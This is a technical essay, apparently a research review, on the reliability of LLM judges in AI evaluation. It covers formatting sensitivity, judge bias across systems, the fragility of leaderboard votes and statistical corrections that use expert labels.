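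Models with at least 70 billion parameters benefited substantially from the experts' criteria. Smaller ones made mistakes with numbers and terminology even when given the criteria. The weights assigned to the criteria could make such mistakes worse. Wrongly accepting the main operation can add as many as 5 points to the score, while a mistake about the remaining details adds about 0.6. Calculating the total outside the model removes arithmetic errors but can't correct a wrong verdict on a criterion.

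A judge therefore needs someone to write it a good rubric, and it must also be capable of applying that rubric. The maintainer's objection to the `LOG_WARNING()` patch in FrontierCode is another thing a judge could hardly know without being told.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

When an answer is borderline, small changes to its text can change a judge's verdict, even changes that should make no difference, such as an added blank line. Answer order and padding can also change the verdicts of some chat judges. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built by RAND, an American research organisation, that tests for a wider range of such effects.

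The tool has a model rewrite answers whose correct grades are known. Some rewrites change only spacing, wording or length, so the grade should stay the same. Others change the answer enough to reverse the correct verdict. The tool also submits identical answers repeatedly. Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on school essays marked from 1 to 6 (Persuade) and on two sets of safety questions. The table shows how often the four judges, on average, gave the expected grade. The layout row averages three tests.

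| Change to the answer | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, identical answer repeated | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout only | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting disrupts judges more than paraphrasing does, except on FORTRESS. That is doubtful for the essays. When essays were repeated unaltered, the judges gave the expected mark to only 37.5% of them, slightly fewer than when the layout changed, so formatting can't be the main reason the judges missed the expected mark.

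Many of the essay failures may come from a consistent difference in strictness rather than instability, because a judge that always marks one point too high also fails this test every time. On the repeated essays, Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks correlated at 0.94 with the expected marks but were 0.9 points off on average, which looks more like a consistent difference than random variation.

HarmBench gives better evidence that formatting affects accuracy, which was about 13 points lower with layout changes than with repetition. But each test used only about ten original answers, so one or two unusual answers could produce a difference of that size. The FORTRESS result in the last row may be more serious, because the judges often kept their verdict after a rewrite that should have reversed it.

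The tool is more useful than these first results because anyone can run it on more answers from their own field. Users could separate a judge's sensitivity to changes from its ordinary inaccuracy by comparing the effect of each change with that of repeating the test unchanged, and by comparing each verdict with the judge's earlier verdict as well as the expected one.

### Where the fields differ

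These causes can affect a judge in any field, but the resulting errors are easier to detect in some fields than in others, partly because only some fields have an easy independent check. Running a program or compiling a Lean proof can expose a mistake that every judge on a panel shares, because neither check relies on a language model. No comparable check exists for most medical advice or for literature summaries, so finding a shared mistake there means paying an expert to look for it.

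Fields also differ in whether experts share a standard. Olympiad graders mostly agree on whether a proof is valid, so a judge that often contradicts them is probably faulty. Physicians agree much less about HealthBench replies, and maintainers sometimes reject patches that their own projects have merged. In these fields, a judge can be wrong by one expert's standard and right by another's.

The standard can vary within a field too. The questions about statutes had official answers that settled what was correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a more interpretive legal task, the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Experienced members of the chamber and judges assessed several models' work, and another model's grades differed substantially from theirs. The researchers conclude that adjudication is an act of interpretation. If so, a list of correct answers could not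 settle every disagreement about a grade. A developer who wants a model to grade such work must first decide whose interpretation it should follow.

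## How evaluator errors change a comparison between systems

A judge that makes mistakes on single answers can still pick the better of two systems, provided it makes the same mistakes with both. Suppose a share $p$ of a system's outputs are good. The judge accepts a share $s$ of good outputs and rejects a share $c$ of bad ones. The pass rate it reports, $q$, combines the good outputs that it accepts with the bad ones that it fails to reject:

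$$q = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

In the example below, 60% of system A's outputs and 55% of system B's are good. The judge accepts 95% of good outputs from either system. It rejects 90% of A's bad outputs and, depending on the case, 90% or 75% of B's.

| | True rate | Same errors on both | Laxer with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| System B | 55% | 56.75% | 63.5% |
| A's lead | 5 points | 4.25 points | −2.5 points |

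When the errors are the same for both systems, the formula gives

$$q_A - q_B = (s + c - 1)(p_A - p_B)$$

so this judge shrinks the gap to 85% of its true size. The order stays right as long as $s + c$ is above 1, which only requires the judge to accept good outputs more often than bad ones. The smaller gap takes more data to detect. With a perfect judge, about 750 outputs from each system would bring the margin of error down to the size of the gap, and with this judge it takes about 1,030.

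B, the worse system, scores higher than A if the judge accepts more than 19.4% of B's bad outputs, compared with 10% of A's. More data would not correct this error, and with about 2,900 outputs from each system, B's false lead would look statistically significant. The problem is also hard to detect from the judge's overall accuracy, which is still high at 93% on A's outputs and 86% on B's.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, a judge that makes errors at the same rates for two systems makes the difference between them harder to detect, while one whose error rates differ between systems can reverse their ranking. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) found that if a judge behaves the same way towards all systems, its scores are enough to recover the right ranking with two score levels, but not with three or more. Suppose answers can earn 0, 1 or 2 points. Half of system A's answers deserve a 2 and half a 0,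 for an average of 1.0. Of system B's answers, 90% deserve a 1 and the rest a 0, for an average of 0.9. A judge gives 2 points to 30% of the answers that deserve a 1, whichever system wrote them, and scores the rest correctly. Only B has answers that deserve a 1, so its average rises to 1.17 while A's stays at 1.0.

Without correct labels, it is hard to tell whether a judge makes errors equally often on the systems being compared. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judges looked for invented facts in 200 answers from each of two small models that coach people on dental hygiene. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged the Qwen model 17.5 percentage points more often than the Granite model. The other four judges found gaps of 1.0 to 3.5 points, which could all be due to chance. GPT-6.1 Sol raised 39 flags that no other judge supported, 29 of them on the Qwen model. Without those 39, its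 gap falls to 8 points. GPT-6.1 Sol may have been too strict with Qwen, or it may have caught errors that the others missed. An expert would have to read the flagged answers to find out which.

### Pairwise votes and leaderboard ratings

Similar arithmetic applies to votes between two answers. If system A deserves to win a share $w$ of comparisons and a random share $\varepsilon$ of the votes is flipped, its recorded win rate is

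$$w' = (1-\varepsilon)\,w + \varepsilon\,(1-w), \qquad w' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(w - \tfrac12\right)$$

A flip rate of 0.2 turns a 75% win rate into 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%.

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena's turn win rates into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use. On the usual scale, the ratings $R$ of two systems predict how often one beats the other:

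$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}, \qquad R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$$

A 75% win rate is a lead of 191 Elo points, while the recorded 65% is a lead of only 108. Close contests need many more votes. If A's true win rate is 52%, about 2,400 votes are enough for the lead to match the margin of error. At a flip rate of 0.2, the recorded win rate is 51.2% and the votes needed rise to about 6,700. This is the same 2.8-fold increase as for preference labels, because the flips shrink the lead over 50% to 0.6 of its size and $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$.

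When many systems are compared, a program looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A win over a strong opponent then raises a rating more than a win over a weak one, whereas a plain average of win rates doesn't account for the opponent's strength. Chatbot Arena has counted a tie as half a win for each side. As with reward scores, only the differences between ratings matter, so the site fixed Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points and rated the other models relative to it.

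The model can also rate systems that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A's rating is 382 points above C's, and the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time. Random flips also distort this prediction. At a flip rate of 0.2, the first two win rates fall to 65%, and the model then predicts that A would beat C 78% of the time. The recorded votes between A and C would give 74%. No set of ratings fits all three win rates, so the result depends slightly on which pairs are compared most often.

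### Rare failures

Developers often want to know which of two systems fails less often, and judges are least helpful when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound answers. System A fails on one answer in 1,000 and system B on two. In 100,000 answers from each, the judge flags

- 90 real failures and 999 sound answers from A, or 1,089 in total
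- 180 real failures and 998 sound answers from B, or 1,178 in total.

B fails twice as often as A but receives only 8% more flags. If the judge's false alarm rate were 1.1% on A's answers and 1.0% on B's, A would receive 1,189 flags and look worse than B. To compare these systems, a developer would have to know the false alarm rates to within a tenth of a percentage point. Even if the rates are equal, detecting the difference takes about 109,000 answers from each system, compared with about 11,500 for a perfect judge.

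MagicSchool AI, which makes AI tools for schools, had this problem with 21 automatic evaluators, each looking for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or mishandling of a student's safety. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases, and only 24 of the flags (0.6%) were correct. Each evaluator checked every case, giving about 52,000 verdicts, of which 7.6% were false alarms.

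The team then made many of the rubrics less strict and chose a judge model for each evaluator. It usually ran the judge several times and flagged an answer only if the answer failed every run. This left 88 flags, and 43 of them (49%) were correct. The evaluators also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written to test them, although this is little evidence of how well they catch milder ones. The improvement may be smaller on new material, because the team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases. The team also checked the two sets of flags differently, using fixed rules for part of the first set and reading every flag in the second.

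If the 43 real failures were the only ones, the failure rate was 0.08%. A judge that caught all 43 and had a 1% false alarm rate would also raise about 520 false alarms, so fewer than one in twelve of its flags would be correct.

False alarm rates can also change over time. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. Anyone comparing that week's product with the previous week's would have seen a large but false drop in accuracy.

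### How few votes decide first place

Leaderboards collect tens of thousands of votes, but the top systems can be so close that a handful of votes decides their order. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two systems, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ratings.

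| Leaderboard | Who voted | Votes in total | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Model judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
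| MT-Bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4, and two votes decided which ranked first. In those votes, the second-placed version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets affect the ratings far more than ordinary results do, as do flipped preference labels on clear-cut pairs.

This is a search for the worst case, and losing two random votes would almost never change the leader. The result mainly means that the two versions were practically tied. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because of its careful questions and skilled annotators. A simpler explanation is that its top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, were further apart. The fragility is also not limited to AI, since removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in the same analysis.

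A leaderboard can avoid overstating such leads by publishing a range of ranks. Chatbot Arena's operators, then called LMArena, began doing this in November 2025. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst possible rank is one plus the number whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Four models then had a best possible rank of first. The site had previously shown only the best possible rank, which favored new models with few votes. Ranges don't remove the problem completely, though. In some of the data sets that Huang and colleagues studied, a sole leader by confidence intervals also lost that status when they removed a few votes.

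### Private tests and unequal sampling

Confidence intervals are valid only if developers publish whatever score a model gets. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena and published only the results they chose. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

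When a developer publishes only the best of several scores, random error tends to inflate the published score. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can choose to publish the higher score still benefits from the noise. With margins of error of about ±21 points, as in this test, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 21 points too high on average.

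The size of the advantage depends on how many votes each model receives. LMArena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports this. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high before any new votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave much larger gains, but they describe the results inconsistently, reporting about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. If variants do differ in quality, testing them to pick the best one is legitimate.

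The site also showed some models far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons in a day, compared with at most 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka. The operators say they weight votes so that sampling doesn't bias the ratings. Even with weighting, a model with a tenth as many votes has a margin of error about three times as wide.

More comparisons also give a developer more user prompts to train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge, so the gain in human votes is unknown.

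The two sides also dispute the share of data that open models received, though their figures are close. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 9% went to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models with public weights, which makes 38.6% together. LMArena puts the share at 40.9% and accuses the researchers of reporting 8.8%, but that figure covers only fully open-source models.

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), allow every developer to test several variants privately. If a tested model is later released, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also lists the models it retires. Singh and colleagues had earlier found 205 models that it had dropped from comparisons without notice.

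### Changing the judge

A model judge's agreement with people on single answers can differ from its agreement with them on system rankings, as Gera and colleagues showed with 48 judge set-ups. Han and Kim ran a test, specified in advance, of the claim often made that judges rank systems well even when they disagree with people about single answers. Five judges compared answers in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine systems, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, 33 met directly, and the human votes gave a statistically clear winner in 23 of those.

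| Judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall's tau | Pairs ranked differently from voters | Clear verdicts that match the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 of 36 | 7 of 14 |

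Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain part of its poor result. The voters' ranking also reflects taste, so Opus may have disagreed with them because it gave more weight to accuracy.

The judges' rankings differed from the voters' because the judges favoured particular developers. Compared with the voters, Opus scored Anthropic's systems 10 percentage points higher and Alibaba's 19 points lower. Flash-Lite scored Google's systems 16 points higher and Anthropic's 11 points lower. The voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges placed it fourth. If the voters are taken as the standard, the judges' errors differed between systems, like the errors that reversed the order in the first example.

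More verdicts did not help the judges with strong leanings. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to reproduce the voters' choice reliably on 8 of the 23 pairs, and Luna failed on 16. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce it reliably on all but one pair.

Checking one judge against another from a different company caught some of the mistakes. Luna and Haiku reached the same clear verdict on eight pairs, and seven of those verdicts matched the voters'. The check gave no conclusion on the other 15 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one where both differed from the voters. Without human votes, someone could not have known which two judges to trust.

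Judges may be even less interchangeable on creative work. In a test on marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that changing the judge often reordered the models, and that the judges' rankings typically correlated at 0.35 or less with those of human panels.

### Running the same judge again

A judge can also change its verdict from one run to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the judge's majority verdict. The instability was concentrated in certain questions. For each judge, at least eight of the 29 pairs produced the same verdict every time, while for eight others more than 20% of runs went against the majority.

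These figures are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and both judges are old, small models. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so some of the changes may reflect position bias. With the randomness setting at zero, the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some newer judges also change their verdicts between runs. Han and Kim ran each of 500 contests three times, and all three verdicts matched in 81% of contests for GPT-6 Luna, 87% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

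A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and a majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. Yagubyan therefore recommends at least 10 runs per question. That makes sense when the verdict on a particular answer matters, but for comparing systems, it is usually better to use the extra runs on new questions. Suppose two systems are evenly matched and the judge is as unstable as in this study. One run on each of 100 questions gives a win rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Eleven runs on each question reduce it only to about 3.9 points, because the result still depends on which 100 questions were chosen. Using the same 1,100 judgements on 1,100 different questions would reduce it to 1.5 points.

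Repeating the judgment also can't remove the effect of the prompt's wording. Yagubyan reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning and tried both versions on ten questions, with 20 runs for each judge and version. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those majorities were narrow and could have changed by chance, but if a judge's usual verdict differs between the two wordings, more runs won't remove the difference.

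## Correcting judge scores with expert labels

Running a judge again doesn't remove its consistent errors, but experts can measure those errors by labelling a sample of outputs. Developers can then correct the judge's average score over all the outputs, including the many that no expert reads.

### Working back from the pass rate

In the earlier example, a lax judge passed 63.5% of system B's outputs, although only 55% were good. That pass rate, $q$, followed from the true share of good outputs, $p$, and two properties of the judge: the share of good outputs it accepts, $s$, and the share of bad ones it rejects, $c$. Solving the equation for $p$ gives

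$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.635 + 0.75 - 1}{0.95 + 0.75 - 1} = \frac{0.385}{0.70} = 0.55$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Suppose experts label 400 of B's outputs and find 220 good and 180 bad. If the judge accepts 209 of the good ones and rejects 135 of the bad ones, $s$ is 0.95 and $c$ is 0.75. These are only estimates, so the interval around $p$ has to allow for errors in them. Without Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments, the margin of error is

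$$\pm\frac{1.96}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs that only the judge scores, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of good and bad outputs in the experts' sample.

If the judge scores 10,000 more of B's outputs, its raw pass rate has a margin of only ±0.9 points, but that margin is centered on the wrong value. Dividing by 0.70 would widen the margin to ±1.3 points even if the experts knew $s$ and $c$ exactly. When $s$ and $c$ are estimated from 400 labels, the margin is ±4.8 points, and unlimited judge verdicts would reduce it only to ±4.7.

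The experts' 400 labels alone give an estimate of 55% ± 4.9 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts added almost nothing. Lee and colleagues calculated that if half of the outputs are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time to improve the estimate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

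Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, with a tenth of the human votes as labels. The formula brought the average bias close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar models.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, often gets more from the same labels. It starts with the judge's average over the unlabelled outputs and adds the average difference between the expert and the judge on the labelled ones:

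$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} j_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (e_i - j_i)$$

Here $j_i$ is 1 if the judge accepts output $i$ and 0 if not, $e_i$ is the same for the expert, and $m$ is the number of labelled outputs.

Suppose another random sample of 400 outputs from B is slightly better than average. The experts accept 228 (57%) and the judge accepts 260 (65%). The judge accepts 44 that the experts reject and rejects 12 that the experts accept. The average difference is therefore (12 − 44) / 400 = −8 points, and the estimate is 63.5 − 8 = 55.5%. This is closer to the true 55% than the experts' 57% because it adjusts for the judge's pass rate being higher on the sample (65%) than overall (63.5%). The same method works for marks out of 7 or any other numerical score.

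A more general version gives the judge's verdicts a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat p = \bar e_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar j_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar j_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the expert labels, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the formula above. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the classical correction is the same as setting $\lambda = 1/(s+c-1)$, which is 1.43 here. A version called PPI++ sets $\lambda$ to minimize the variance. The table shows the margins for B with 400 labels and 10,000 judge verdicts.

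| Method | Weight on the judge | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | ±4.9 points |
| PPI++ | 0.72 | ±3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | ±3.7 points |
| Classical correction | 1.43 | ±4.8 points |

With the best weight, 400 labels are worth about as much as 800 without a judge.

The one advantage of the classical correction over prediction-powered inference is that it still works when the share of good outputs differs between the expert-labelled sample and the outputs being scored, provided that $s$ and $c$ are the same in both sets. The shares can differ because experts labelled an older batch, or because they chose extra bad outputs to measure how often the judge misses them. Prediction-powered inference gives a biased answer in these cases.

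### Separate labels for each system

Values of $s$ and $c$ measured on one system can be wrong for another. In the earlier example, the judge rejected 90% of system A's bad outputs but only 75% of B's. If a developer corrects B's score with A's rates, they get (0.635 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 62.9%. B then appears to beat A, whose true rate is 60%, by a wider margin than before the correction.

Fiedler found this problem in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer. The table shows the results when Mistral Large was the judge. The estimates are medians from resampled data, so the leads can differ slightly from the other two columns.

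| | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Classical correction, Qwen's rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Classical correction, each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | 80.6% | 66.5% | +14.2 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so Qwen's rates were badly wrong for Gemma. Using each model's own rates removed the false lead, but the interval for the gap between the models ran from −64 to +53 points because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($s + c - 1$ was 0.09). PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the gap, and its interval of 9.0 to 19.5 points did not contain the true value.

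A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted exactly 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers, so I suspect some of those responses contained little reasoning once the final answer was removed. If so, the judges may have been right to reject them as explanations. Qwen's error rates would still have been unsuitable for correcting Gemma's score.

Checking for a statistically significant difference in error rates isn't enough either. On maths questions, the two models did not differ significantly in $s + c - 1$, and their true accuracies were almost equal. Yet when both models' scores were corrected with the same error rates, Gemma appeared to be 8.9 points worse, and the interval excluded zero. A developer without labels for every system should treat a corrected lead of a few points as unproven.

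### How many labels a judge can save

Judges save the fewest expert labels on systems that may be better than the judge, which are the systems developers most want to measure. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that for these systems a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, no matter how many outputs it scores.

The proof assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, that the labelled outputs are a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased and uses only the verdicts. A judge is "no better than the system" if it agrees with the experts at least half of the time but no more often than the system succeeds.

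Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of tasks and a judge agrees with the experts on 95% of outputs. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the system. Even in the best case, where it flags every failure, it also raises one false alarm for each, so half of its flags are wrong. We then have to use the experts' labels to estimate how many flags are real, which is nearly as hard as counting the failures directly.

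The limit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the expert's verdict $e$ and the judge's verdict $j$. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weight, each label is worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels used alone. If the judge errs at least as often as the system fails, the difference $j - e$ varies at least as much as $e$ does. Writing this as $\text{Var}(j-e) \ge \text{Var}(e)$ and expanding the left side gives $\text{Cov}(e,j) \le \text{Var}(j)/2$. For pass-or-fail verdicts, $\text{Cov}(e,j)$ also equals $(s+c-1)\,\text{Var}(e)$. So, for a judge that accepts good outputs more often than bad ones,

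$$\rho^2 = \frac{\text{Cov}(e,j)^2}{\text{Var}(e)\,\text{Var}(j)} \le \frac{s+c-1}{2} \le \frac12$$

and each label is worth at most two.

If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to four. The lax judge could double the effective number of labels for system B because the judge errs on 14% of outputs, while the system fails on 45%. With the same $s$ and $c$ and a system that succeeds 95% of the time, 400 labels combined with the judge's scores would give only about as much precision as 570 labels alone.

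A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed. Suppose 90% of a system's outputs are good and a judge accepts 90% of all outputs at random. It agrees with the experts 82% of the time and its average score is exactly right, but it saves no labels because its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are good.

Dorner and colleagues tested the twofold limit on MMLU and MT-Bench. With judge scores added, each expert label was worth less than two labels used alone, often much less, except when strong judges assessed the far weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but not enough to pass the limit for a system stronger than the judge. Judges have improved greatly since that study, but so have the systems they assess. Judges can save more expert labels when checking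 an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge.

### Choosing what to label

Developers can also save labels by choosing what experts read. When a developer updates a model, experts learn nothing about the change from questions that both versions answer identically. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) therefore uses labels only where the versions differ. If the versions agree on 90% of the questions, the experts can skip those, but the developer still has to run both versions on every question.

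A judge can pick out the most suspicious outputs for experts to read first. Every output must keep some minimum chance of selection, and the decision to label it must come before anyone sees the label. A selected output that had a one-in-five chance of selection then counts five times in the average. Under these rules, a poor judge wastes labels but does not bias the result.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different task, estimating how closely a judge's scores follow human scores. It first calculates how well the judge's scores correlate with those of other models on all items. It then draws 20 random subsets, picks the one whose correlation is closest to that overall figure, and sends only that subset to human annotators.

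Across 15 data sets, the method's average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels. Unell and colleagues estimate that this would save up to about \$1,042 in expert time on one medical data set. But the corrected score is no longer unbiased. The method assumes that if models agree with each other about as much on the subset as on the full data set, the judge will also agree with people about as much. I would trust it less where models share mistakes that experts don't make.

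### Deciding whether to replace annotators

Some developers want to replace human annotators with a judge altogether. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test addresses that decision:

1. At least three people and the judge rate the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and compares, item by item, how closely that person and the judge match the remaining people.
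3. The researcher counts the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is above the person's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
5. The researcher repeats this with each person set aside. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

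The allowance can decide whether a judge passes. Suppose three physicians rate 100 answers. Compared with the first physician, the judge does better on 6 answers, worse on 16 and equally well on 78. The judge therefore does at least as well as the physician on 84% of answers, and the physician does at least as well as the judge on 94%. With an allowance of 20 points, the judge wins this comparison because its 10-point deficit is significantly smaller than 20. If the other two comparisons turn out the same way, the judge passes even though it did worse than every physician. Accepting such a judge may be sensible when physicians are expensive, but a report that a judge passed should state the allowance.

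Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting, and at least one model passed the test on nine of their ten data sets. Because each data set had many chances of a pass, a developer should test the chosen model and prompt again on new items. Including examples in the prompt generally helped, but step-by-step reasoning and combining several models did not bring similar gains.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

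The methods so far assume that each item has one correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study items on which raters could reasonably give either verdict. When raters have to pick one, people and models may tend to choose differently.

Suppose 60 of 100 medical replies are clearly adequate or clearly inadequate, and either verdict is reasonable on the other 40. When forced to choose, the physicians mark all 40 as inadequate. Judge X gets all 60 clear cases right but marks the 40 unclear replies as adequate, so it agrees with the physicians 60% of the time. Judge Y gets 10 clear cases wrong but matches the physicians on all the unclear ones, so it agrees with them 90% of the time. A developer would choose Y, although X never gave an unreasonable verdict.

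Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every verdict they consider reasonable. In the example, X would then score 100% and Y 90%. The final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than judges selected using ratings that allowed several verdicts.

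Guerdan and colleagues warn that this problem also affects prediction-powered inference. In the example, the method would lower X's pass rate by 40 points to match a habit of the physicians. Reporting a range would be more informative, with the unclear replies counted as failures for the lower bound and as passes for the upper bound.

### Collecting the labels

Experts should give their first verdicts without seeing each other's verdicts, the judge's verdict or the name of the system. The developer should keep those first verdicts even after the experts settle their differences, because only independent verdicts show how often experts disagree.

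A second expert needs to grade only some of the items. The Open Proof Corpus used a second grader for about one proof in ten, which was enough for a rough estimate of disagreement. A third expert can then focus on the disputed items, with both graders' written reasons in hand. That expert should also review a random sample of items on which everyone agreed, since experts can overlook the same flaw. Experts should look at a judge's objections only after recording their own verdicts.

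Google's October 2026 audit guidance, as Lagonsin (2026) describes it in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, focuses more on auditing the judge than the experts. Google recommends scoring the same output several times to see whether the scores vary, and comparing the judge with experts using statistics that account for chance agreement. It also advises giving each criterion to a separate evaluator and running at least two different models on the same output.

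These checks are useful, but none measures how strict the judge is with each system. I would add each system's $s$ and $c$ to the audit, because a developer needs them to correct the scores.

### When the experts are wrong

All these corrections move the judge's score towards the score that the experts would have given, so they can make an accurate score worse if the experts are wrong. Suppose 95% of a system's outputs are good and a judge labels every output correctly. If the experts make random mistakes on 5% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones, they accept 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of outputs. The correction would then move the judge's score from the true value of 95% towards 90.5%.

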